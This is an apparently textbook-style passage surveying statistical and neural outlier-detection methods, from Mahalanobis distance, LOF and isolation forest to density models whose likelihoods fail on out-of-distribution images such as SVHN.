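Separate z-scores miss odd combinations, such as the high engine speed and low road speed of a car with a slipping clutch. The gap between the two speeds exposed that fault, but somebody had to think of checking the gap. The Mahalanobis distance, D, works from the data instead:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements and μ is the list of their means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data vary little.

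With two measurements, z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the car, ρ is 0.9. The faulty reading, with one speed 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below, has a D² of 8.55/0.19, or 45. If both speeds were 1.5 standard deviations above average, the pair would be just as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its D² would be only 0.45/0.19, or 2.4. When the readings are normally distributed, 99.9% of ordinary pairs have a D² below 13.8, which is far less than that of the faulty reading.

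*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) explains that rotating, shifting or rescaling the data does not change distances of this kind, so the result does not depend on the units. A shift in one measurement can still be diluted by the others, though. When all measurements are independent and have the same spread, the Mahalanobis distance amounts to the total distance from the mean, so it gives the same poor AUROC as before for one shifted measurement among 10,000.

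Masking also remains a problem with Mahalanobis distance. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, including three dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the covariance matrix in their own direction, so their Mahalanobis distances are not very high.

The standard remedy is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). The analyst chooses a number h, between half the data and all of it, and looks for the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the h points that form the most compact cloud. Their mean and (rescaled) covariance go into the distance formula. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm, FastMCD, takes a short cut:

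1. Draw a few points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure every point's Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
3. Keep the h nearest points and recompute the mean and covariance from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the determinant stops falling.
5. Start again from other random draws and keep the best result.

Each repetition either lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, but the search can end in a merely local best, hence the many starts.

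With the MCD, the three dinosaurs stand out clearly. The rhesus monkey and the human, which have large brains for their bodies, are the species nearest the opposite edge of the cloud. Hubert and colleagues give a second example with 13 measurements of each of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none, whereas the robust version showed seven clear outliers.

The method needs plenty of data. Hubert and colleagues recommend having more than five times as many items as measurements, though their own wine data falls slightly short of this. Rousseeuw and Hubert use other methods when there are more than about 20 measurements. The method is still used, and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applies it to neural-network features.

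Even a perfect covariance matrix describes only a single oval cloud. Suppose an office averages about 10 °C at night and 20 °C by day, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If half the readings come from each period, the overall mean is 15 °C. A reading of 15 °C gets the lowest possible outlier score, although it is five standard deviations from both the night and day averages.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

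The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example. It assumes only that ordinary inputs have others close by, whatever the shape of the data. With a thousand training readings from the office, most ordinary temperatures have five neighbours within a small fraction of a degree. The reading of 15 °C is typically about two degrees from its nearest training reading, so its score is much higher.

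Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the score changes with the units. Salaries in pounds will dominate the distance over ages in years, so analysts usually rescale the columns first. They also have to choose k. If a data set contains six copies of the same fraudulent payment and k is 5, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and looks ordinary. A larger k would expose the copies but make the score less sensitive to local detail. New inputs checked against clean data don't have this problem, because they are not counted as each other's neighbours.

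A single distance threshold also relies on the data being about equally dense everywhere. For example, a road might run through a village with houses 10 m apart, then through farmland with a farmhouse every 100 m. A hut stands 50 m past the last house of the village. With k = 2, the hut scores 60 m and most farmhouses score 100 m, so any threshold low enough to flag the hut also flags the farmhouses.

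Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues raised this objection to Knorr and Ng's distance-based definition in *LOF* (2000). Their example had 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and an outlier just outside the tight cluster. If the outlier is closer to the tight cluster than the loose points are to each other, no distance rule can flag it without also flagging loose points.

### The local outlier factor

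Breunig and colleagues compare how crowded an input's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The calculation of their local outlier factor (LOF) has four steps:

1. The k-distance of a point o is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance from p to o is the actual distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This stops tiny distances inside a cluster from causing erratic scores.
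3. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
4. The LOF of p is the average local density of those neighbours, divided by the local density of p.

The hut's two nearest neighbours are the last two houses in the village, 50 m and 60 m away. Both distances exceed the houses' own k-distances, so the hut's average reachability distance is 55 m. For each of the two houses the average is 15 m, so the hut's LOF is 55/15, or about 3.7.

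| Building | kNN score (k = 2) | LOF (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| House in mid-village | 10 m | 1.0 |
| Farmhouse in mid-farmland | 100 m | 1.0 |
| Lone hut | 60 m | 3.7 |

Breunig and colleagues proved that the LOF stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster of even density, however loose the cluster is. A point at the edge can score a little higher. In this example, the last house in the village scores 1.25.

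The LOF suits subtle outliers that lie just outside a dense group, but it can miss small groups of outliers, even those far from everything else. If three huts stood in a row, 10 m apart and far from any other building, then with k = 2 each hut's neighbours would be the other two huts, and their LOFs would lie between 0.88 and 1.33. With k = 3, at least one neighbour of each hut would be a distant building, and the scores would rise sharply. So k has to be at least as large as the biggest group of outliers the analyst wants to catch, and nobody knows that size in advance.

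### Hubs in high dimensions

Neighbour methods have another difficulty when there are many measurements. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent measurements, ordinary inputs lie about 100 from the mean and about 141 from each other (the square root of 100² + 100²). An input slightly closer to the mean is also slightly closer to almost every other input. For any given input, about a third of the variation in its squared distances to the others comes from how far those others lie from the mean, which is the same whichever input the distances are measured from.

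As a result, some training examples, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many inputs, while others are near neighbours of hardly any. This effect, called hubness, gives central inputs low outlier scores and peripheral inputs high ones, regardless of their origin.

The same geometry can also hide an extreme outlier. Suppose a broken instrument returns exactly the average value for all 10,000 measurements, which no working instrument would do. The faulty input is only about 100 from every training example, so its kNN score is lower than that of any ordinary input. Its LOF is about 1, because the reachability distance replaces its short distances with its neighbours' longer ones. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero. A developer who realises that unusually low scores can be suspicious can catch this fault by flagging them too.

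Like dilution, hubness is weaker in photos than their number of pixels suggests.

### Isolation forest

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It calculates no distances at all. Their later article, *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012), describes anomalies as "few and different" and argues that this makes them easy to isolate. The algorithm builds many random trees:

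1. Draw a random sample of the training data.
2. Pick a measurement at random, and a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Divide the sample at that point, and go on dividing each part in the same way.
4. Stop when every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.

The path length of an input, h(x), is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the part where the input ends up. (If the tree stopped early, the algorithm adds an estimate of the missing cuts.) The outlier score uses the average path length over all trees:

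s(x) = 2 to the power of −(average h(x)) / c(n)

c(n) = 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

The constant c(n) is a typical path length for a sample of n points, so a typical input scores about 0.5 and an input isolated after very few cuts scores close to 1. The *IsolationForest* module in Weka, a machine-learning library, uses 100 trees and samples of 256 points by default. For 256 points, c is about 10.2, so an input isolated after an average of 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one isolated after an average of 12 scores 0.44.

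Random cuts work well on the ten thermometer readings. The first cut falls at random between 18 and 1,000, so it has a 99.6% chance of landing above 22 and isolating the faulty reading of 1,000 at once. The faulty reading gets an anomaly score of 0.83, while the reading of 22 needs about three cuts and scores 0.57.

Small samples also reduce masking. If 1,000 items in a table of 100,000 are near-identical outliers, a sample of 256 contains only two or three of them on average. These few are easier to isolate than all 1,000 would be together.

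The same method can fail on an extreme outlier that arrives after training. Suppose the forest trained only on the nine ordinary readings. Every cut then lies between 18 and 22, so a new reading of 1,000 follows the same path as a reading of 22 in every tree and gets the same score. An aeroplane among dogs would still have a short path because it would be at the edge on many measurements, but an item with one extreme measurement and many normal ones may not.

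Odd combinations of values are also difficult, because each cut uses only one measurement. Neither of the two speeds for the car with the slipping clutch is near the edge of its range, so random cuts take longer to separate that car's reading from the ordinary ones. A 2010 extension called SCiForest, which Wikipedia's *Isolation forest* mentions, was designed for anomalies that the original handles badly, including clustered ones.

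In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) proved that this popular method detects geometrically isolated points, but noted that its statistical properties are otherwise little understood.

### One-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. It measures the similarity of two inputs with a kernel, usually this one:

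K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. The outlier score is

s(x) = b − Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where xᵢ are the training examples, αᵢ their weights and b the boundary level. A score above zero means that the input lies outside. Training chooses the weights, which add up to 1, so as to make Σ αᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) as small as possible. This puts weight on examples that are unlike the others. Most weights end up at zero, and the examples that keep some weight (the support vectors) trace the edge of the data.

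The developer also chooses a number ν, and no weight may exceed 1/(νn). This limit guarantees that at most a fraction ν of the training examples lies outside the boundary. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 can lie outside it.

The boundary can follow almost any shape, but only if the width σ is right. For the office temperatures, a width of 1 °C gives a reading of 15 °C practically no similarity to the training data, so it falls outside the boundary. With a width of 10 °C and equal weights, the same reading has an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a normal reading of 10 °C. The detector then treats temperatures midway between the night and day readings as the most normal. A tiny width puts a separate boundary around each training example, so nearly every new input falls outside.

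Subtle outliers inside the boundary go undetected, as do outliers in the training set if there are enough of them to make the boundary expand to include them.

### ADBench

By the early 2020s there were dozens of such detectors, each with experiments that supported it. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) was the largest comparison up to then, with 98,436 experiments on 30 algorithms and 57 data sets. Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, meaning they used no labels. The data came from fields such as medicine, finance and security, and ten of the sets consisted of images and text that pretrained networks had turned into numbers. Each algorithm used its default settings, trained on 70% of a data set, anomalies included, and scored the rest.

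None of the unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than all the others. Some newer neural-network detectors did worse than much simpler methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training and tuning neural networks without labels.

To find out why no single method performed best, the researchers made artificial data sets, each containing one type of anomaly. They fitted a statistical model to the normal items in a real data set and altered the model to produce anomalies.

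| Type of anomaly | How Han and colleagues made it | Best unsupervised method |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Multiplied the model's covariance by 5, so the points scatter more widely around the normal clusters | LOF |
| Global | Drew each measurement evenly from slightly more than its full range | kNN |
| Dependency | Kept each measurement's own distribution but removed the relations between measurements | kNN |
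| Clustered | Multiplied the model's means by 5, so the anomalies form groups of their own | One-class SVM |

The clustered anomalies are an exception to the rule that extreme outliers are easy to detect. They sit well away from the normal data, yet the LOF, the best method for local anomalies, did poorly on them. It scores each item by comparing it with its neighbours, and a clustered anomaly's neighbours are other anomalies. The local anomalies overlap heavily with the normal data, but Breunig and colleagues designed the LOF to detect that kind of outlier. How hard an outlier is to detect therefore depends on how well the method suits it, as well as on how far out it is.

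Han and colleagues also duplicated the anomalies in the real data sets up to six times. With six copies, the AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16%. This is large-scale masking, since the methods depend on anomalies being rare.

On the real data, most methods that learned from a few labelled anomalies beat the best unsupervised method once they had labels for 1% of the anomalies. On the artificial local, global and dependency anomalies, though, most of these methods did worse than the best unsupervised one. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples cannot represent anomalies that each differ in their own way. Knowing the type of anomaly in advance could help more than having some examples of it.

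### Pretrained detectors for tables

Choosing a method remains difficult. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) still cites the ADBench result as a reason to look for new detectors. *FoMo X* (2026) points out that selecting a method, its settings and a threshold is hard without labels and often takes up most of the work.

The main new idea since ADBench is to train one detector in advance and use it on any table. Shen and colleagues introduced the first such model, FoMo-0D, in 2025. Ding, Wen and colleagues introduced a larger one, OUTFORMER, in *From Zero to Hero* (2026). It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and has 45 million parameters. They trained it on about 1.5 million artificial tables that contained labelled outliers. An analyst gives it a table of ordinary items along with the new items, and it returns a score for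 each new item without retraining or changes to its settings.

The artificial tables came from three kinds of statistical model, which produced five types of outlier. An early version of the detector, trained on one kind of table, had an average AUROC of 92.0% on ADBench. Training the same network on a mixture of all the kinds lowered this to 89.8%, but a training schedule that favoured tables of suitable difficulty raised it to 92.6%.

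Ding and colleagues tested the final OUTFORMER model on ADBench and two new collections. OddBench has 690 real tables with anomalies such as fraud, failures and defects. OvRBench has 756 tables in which one class counts as normal and items from the others count as outliers. They compared OUTFORMER with eleven other methods, including kNN and TabPFN-OD, which uses a pretrained network for tables to predict each column from the others and then averages the errors.

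OUTFORMER had the best average rank on ADBench, but its lead over kNN (p = 0.06), TabPFN-OD (p = 0.12) and the diffusion-based method DTE-NP (p = 0.06) was not statistically significant, although Ding and colleagues write that it significantly outperformed all the other methods there. Across all three collections, these four methods were statistically tied on AUROC. OUTFORMER beat kNN on 45% of the tables, tied on 14% and lost on 41%.

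The network trained on more than a million tables significantly outperformed every other method on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are outliers, so false alarms among the highest scores lower this measure more than they lower AUROC. The network's advantage therefore matters where people have to investigate each alarm. Overall, though, distance to the nearest neighbours ranks outliers about as well as the network does.

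These results are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, even on the same data sets, because Ding and colleagues trained the detectors only on normal items. This removes masking and probably inflates kNN's results.

Their artificial data also allow a direct comparison between outliers with extreme values and outliers that break the usual relations between measurements. A copula (a formula for how measurements vary together) generated some of the tables, and a network of causes and effects generated others. The figures are AUROCs.

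| Tables | Outliers | kNN | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | Values pushed to the edges of their range | 89.0% | 77.6% |
| Copula | Relations between measurements broken | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Causal | Extra noise in a measurement | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| Causal | Causal links cut or reversed | 98.0% | 96.4% |

In the copula tables, outliers with broken relations are harder to detect than those with extreme values. The isolation forest's performance drops the most, as would be expected from a method that splits the data on one measurement at a time. In the causal tables, outliers with extreme values are slightly harder to detect. Ding and colleagues note that a broken causal link sometimes produces extreme values too, because its effects spread to every measurement further along the chain.

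A pretrained detector also relies on assumptions about outliers, which come from its training tables. When Ding and colleagues trained a network only on copula tables with broken relations, it reached an AUROC of 99.4% on outliers of that type, far above kNN. On each of the other four types, it scored between 75% and 81%, below kNN.

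## Detection by probability and reconstruction

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. Each photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The distance between two such lists is a poor measure of how similar the photos' contents are. Two kinds of neural network can instead learn what ordinary images look like. A density model learns to estimate how probable each image is, and the detector flags improbable ones. An autoencoder learns to compress images and rebuild them, and the detector flags those the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

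### Density scoring

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a probability model to a network's training data and rejecting any input with too low a density. The outlier score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the model's density at x. This works well on the office temperatures that defeated the Mahalanobis distance. A model made of two normal curves, one around 10 °C and one around 20 °C, gives a reading of 15 °C a density about 134,000 times lower than a reading of 10 °C.

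Two curves can't describe photos, so researchers use neural networks. A normalizing flow, such as the network Glow, turns an image x into another list of the same length, f(x), by reversible steps. Training adjusts f so that the lists follow a standard normal distribution, whose density p_z is easy to compute. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. PixelCNN, another design, predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses and rebuilds images, and also yields an approximate density.

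All three learn by raising the density they assign to the training images. The total probability is always 1, so raising the density in one place lowers it elsewhere. Images unlike the training data should therefore get low densities.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder squeezes an input x into a short code, and the decoder turns the code back into a full-sized copy, x̂. Training minimises the difference between the two on ordinary data, and the same difference then serves as the outlier score:

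s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Bouman and Heskes, in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025), point out that this score assumes anomalies are harder to rebuild. That isn't always true, as a very simple autoencoder shows. Suppose the office has two thermometers that always nearly agree, at about 10 °C by night and 20 °C by day. An autoencoder with a code of one number can store their average and rebuild both readings from it.

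| Readings | Rebuilt as | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C and 20 °C (ordinary) | 20 °C and 20 °C | 0 |
| 10 °C and 20 °C (one thermometer is faulty) | 15 °C and 15 °C | 50 |
| 15 °C and 15 °C (never seen in training) | 15 °C and 15 °C | 0 |
| 60 °C and 60 °C (the office is on fire) | 60 °C and 60 °C | 0 |

An autoencoder trained on readings from thermometers that normally agree detects the subtle outlier in which the thermometers disagree, even though each reading is ordinary by itself. It misses a fire that raises all the readings together, because the thermometers still agree.

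Large networks can fail in the same two ways. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), Bouman and Heskes showed that autoencoders can accurately rebuild anomalies that lie between groups of normal data, like the readings of 15 °C, or beyond the normal data, like the fire. Anomalies in the training set make detection harder still, because the network learns to rebuild those too. A longer code also weakens the detector. If the code is as long as the input, the network can copy everything.

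### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on the view that density models were safer by testing them on images from other collections. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the density of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. SVHN should have been easy to flag because house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

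The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The same test was also run on two collections of small greyscale images, with Fashion-MNIST (clothing) for training and MNIST (handwritten digits) for testing.

| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
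| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Glow assigned a higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photos it had trained on. The gap between SVHN and new CIFAR-10 photos was 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photo. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted upward, not just the scores of a few odd images.

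When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN instead, it did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photos than to SVHN images. But Glow did assign SVHN images higher density than its training data when it was trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same kind of result. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped much either, because SVHN images had higher density throughout training.

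### Why simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term in Glow's formula, because SVHN's advantage came from that term. They built a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every image, but SVHN still scored higher.

Their explanation for that version is that the two collections have similar average images, but SVHN images vary less around the average. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the density is highest near the average image and falls with distance from it, the collection that stays closer to the average gets the higher density. Likewise, the broken instrument had a Mahalanobis distance of zero because it returned only average values.

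The predictions from this explanation turned out to be right. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both collections. Images of one uniform colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. But the derivation uses an approximation that Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call crude, and it applies only to the simplified Glow.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. If outliers come from a source Q and the model is P, then

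average of −log p(x) over the outliers = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average score that a perfect model of Q would give Q's own images, and it is low for simple images. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount added to that average by using P instead of a perfect model. A detector needs only the divergence, but the average of −log p(x) also includes the entropy.

In published results, a Glow trained on SVHN itself gave house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, so their entropy is at most about that. The penalty would have had to be at least 1.4 bits for them to score as high as the CIFAR-10 photos. If 2.057 is close to their true entropy, the actual penalty was only about 0.33 bits.

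The formula also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. CIFAR-10 photos are more complex than house numbers, so both terms lower the likelihood that a model of house numbers assigns to them. However, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not compare the two terms experimentally, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions.

### Typicality tests

If a model gives some outliers an unusually high density, a detector could flag unusually high densities as well as low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that ordinary high-dimensional data lie far from the mean, even though the density is highest there. The paper's Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, never generated anything that looked like a house number, although it gave house numbers a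 high density. A region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if it is small enough.

Their test computes the average of −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and compares it with the average over the training data. It flags the batch if the difference is too large in either direction. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from ordinary data that the model did not train on and measure how much the average varies by chance.

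The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged, with false alarm rates of 1% to 2%.

| Glow trained on | Outliers | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test fixes the original problem only for batches, and it often misses subtle outliers. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photo as CIFAR-10 but different classes, and the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

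Detection by density can also fail on extreme outliers. When Glow was trained on CelebA's faces, the densities it assigned to CIFAR photos were centred on almost the same value as those it assigned to faces. No threshold on density can separate such outliers from normal data, because they are neither too improbable nor too probable. This is possible under Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula, in which a large penalty and a low entropy can add up to an ordinary score.

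Li and colleagues object that "typical" has no single meaning. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, suppose that an input has the value 1 for every measurement. Its distance from the mean is 100, which is typical. But its measurements average 1, while the averages of ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its average is 100 standard deviations from 0. Somebody has to choose which quantity to check, and the right choice depends on what the outliers are like.

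### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

Another repair is to remove the entropy from the score. The detector uses a second model, r, which describes images in general, and computes

s(x) = log r(x) − log p(x)

A simple image gets a high density from both models, so its simplicity largely cancels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that H(Q) drops out of the average exactly, leaving KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R), where R is the distribution that r describes. The score is high if the general model fits the outliers much better than the model of the training data does.

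The methods differ in where the second model comes from. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Ren and colleagues trained it on randomly altered copies of the training images so that it would learn the background, while Schirrmeister and colleagues trained it on millions of unrelated images. Serrà and colleagues compressed each image with an ordinary format such as PNG instead of using a second network, and used the file size in place of −log r(x). Researchers call this a complexity correction.

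Each choice of r assumes something about the outliers, and the detector can fail when that assumption is wrong. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. These are some of its AUROCs.

| Outliers | Density alone | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
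| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 100% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 49.0% |

Both corrections detect the digits but miss outliers that density alone had caught. The complexity correction fails on noise because noise hardly compresses. Noise has a very low density, which should mark it as an outlier, but subtracting its large file size cancels that evidence.

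Some of these failures are specific to VAEs, for which the usual ratios work poorly. Xiao and colleagues designed a ratio for VAEs that measures how much the density rises when part of the model is refitted to a single input. The better version had an AUROC of at least 96% on all eight sets of outliers in the same comparison, but it needs a separate optimisation for every input. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found that detectors trained on altered copies of ordinary images also fail on certain sets of outliers (*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2021).

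### Errors in the model

The models may be estimating density incorrectly. CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of house numbers, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 might be expected to give them a density of zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the failures on such errors. They doubt that density is the wrong thing to measure for the outliers people care about.

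In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, along with general-purpose transformations that would suit almost any image. House numbers have smooth surfaces and clean edges, so a network that has learned mainly about neighbouring pixels predicts them well.

Zhang and colleagues also show that even a minimal error can make detection fail, so better models may not solve the problem. Suppose a model matches Glow on CIFAR-10 photos but mistakenly gives one millionth of its probability to house numbers. Suppose also that it spreads this millionth over house numbers as accurately as the Glow trained on SVHN does. The error lowers the density of each photo by one part in a million, which is too little for any test to detect.

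Making the house numbers a million times less probable adds 20 bits per image, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension. The house numbers score 2.06 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for the photos, and fewer bits mean higher density. House numbers would therefore still have a much higher density than the photos even if the model generated a house number only once in a million images.

The two explanations are therefore complementary. The model mistakenly gives the outliers a little probability, and their simplicity concentrates it into a very high density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

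### Why even a perfect density can fail

Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that even a density model with no errors would not be enough to guarantee outlier detection. Density depends on how the data are described, as the example of squares measured by side or by area showed. They propose that a detector with unlimited data should flag the same outliers after any reversible change of description, because such a change keeps all the information. Density scoring can flag different outliers after such a change.

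Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak assumptions, inputs can be converted to a form in which they all have the same density, however many measurements each input contains. For example, somebody could record each office temperature as a percentile of all the office's readings. A reading of 15 °C becomes 50%, because half the readings are lower, and it can be converted back exactly. But percentiles are evenly spread by construction, so the reading of 15 °C no longer stands out, even with a perfect model. A typicality test fails too, because every input is exactly typical. Other conversions can reverse the order of the densities, so that the most ordinary inputs look the strangest.

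A critic could object that nobody would choose such an awkward description. They reply that pixel values are also an arbitrary choice, since the same photo can be stored as a JPEG file or as the features of a network. If density scoring works on pixels, it is because pixels happen to suit the outliers in question, and the developer should state that assumption.

Le Lan and Dinh, unlike Zhang and colleagues, assume that the true density is above zero everywhere. If outliers never overlap with ordinary inputs, a perfect model gives them a density of zero in any coordinates, so it would catch them all. Le Lan and Dinh's coordinate argument applies to outliers that the ordinary source could produce but rarely does, and subtle outliers are more likely than extreme ones to be of this kind.

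### Better densities and worse detectors

For Li and colleagues, density scoring answers a different question from the one the user asked. The user wants to know how likely it is that an input came from another source. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and p(x) alone does not determine it. Ranking inputs by this quantity gives the same order as the likelihood ratio of Neyman and Pearson, which does not depend on how the data are described.

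In their example, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and outliers follow N(2, 1). The detector scores each input x by its density under a model N(μ, 1). When μ = 0, the model is exactly right, and the score depends only on how far x is from 0.

To find the AUROC, let X be a random ordinary input and Y a random outlier. The outlier scores higher if Y² > X², which is the same as (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0. The difference Y − X and the sum Y + X each have mean 2 and standard deviation √2, and they are independent. Each is therefore positive with probability Φ(√2), or 0.921. The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, so

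AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

Suppose that μ is a very large negative number. Every input lies far to the right of the model's mean, so the score always rises with x. The outlier then scores higher whenever Y > X, which has a probability of 0.921. This is the best possible AUROC, because the likelihood ratio also rises with x. A detector of this kind therefore performs best when its model fits the data infinitely badly.

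The bad model performs better only because its distribution happens to be shifted away from the outliers. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the model would do far worse than chance.

| Mean of the model (μ) | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Towards −∞ | 92.1% | 7.9% |

A developer who does not know which side the outliers will be on can use the true density to cover both sides, but its AUROC here is 6.6 percentage points below the best possible. The gap almost disappears for extreme outliers. With outliers around 6, the true density gives an AUROC of 99.998%, compared with a best possible 99.999%.

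Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They fitted one normal distribution per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier and tested it on photos of classes that ImageNet lacks. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one in which every feature varies equally and independently, the model fit ordinary photos worse, but detection steadily improved. They also trained flows of various sizes on CelebA. The worst-fitting flows detected CIFAR-10 photos poorly, but beyond a certain point detection declined as the fit improved.

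One reason is that a good density model records details irrelevant to the user. Suppose half of a training set shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and half shows cats of 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model rates every dog as 100 times less probable than a cat. If the user wants to detect other animals, the model should record only "cat" and "dog". Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should model a coarser description of the input.

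### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, led to new versions of both ideas. Developers add random noise to training images and train a network to remove it. To score a new image, the detector adds noise to it, uses the network to remove the noise, and measures how much the result differs from the original. This difference is a reconstruction error, with noise rather than a short code hiding the image's details.

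Diffusion models generate far better images than Glow, but they are still not dependable outlier detectors. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a model trained on ImageNet, by scoring images with its training loss. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist, which contains images of plants and animals, but failed badly on Textures, which contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns. It often rebuilt the textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

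Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how outliers can have smaller errors than ordinary images. For the best possible denoiser of ordinary images, the average error on outliers minus the average error on ordinary images equals a penalty for using the wrong denoiser, which is never negative, plus the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise. If the outliers are much easier to denoise, as plain images are, this difference outweighs the penalty. The formula closely resembles Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's, with ease of denoising in place of low entropy.

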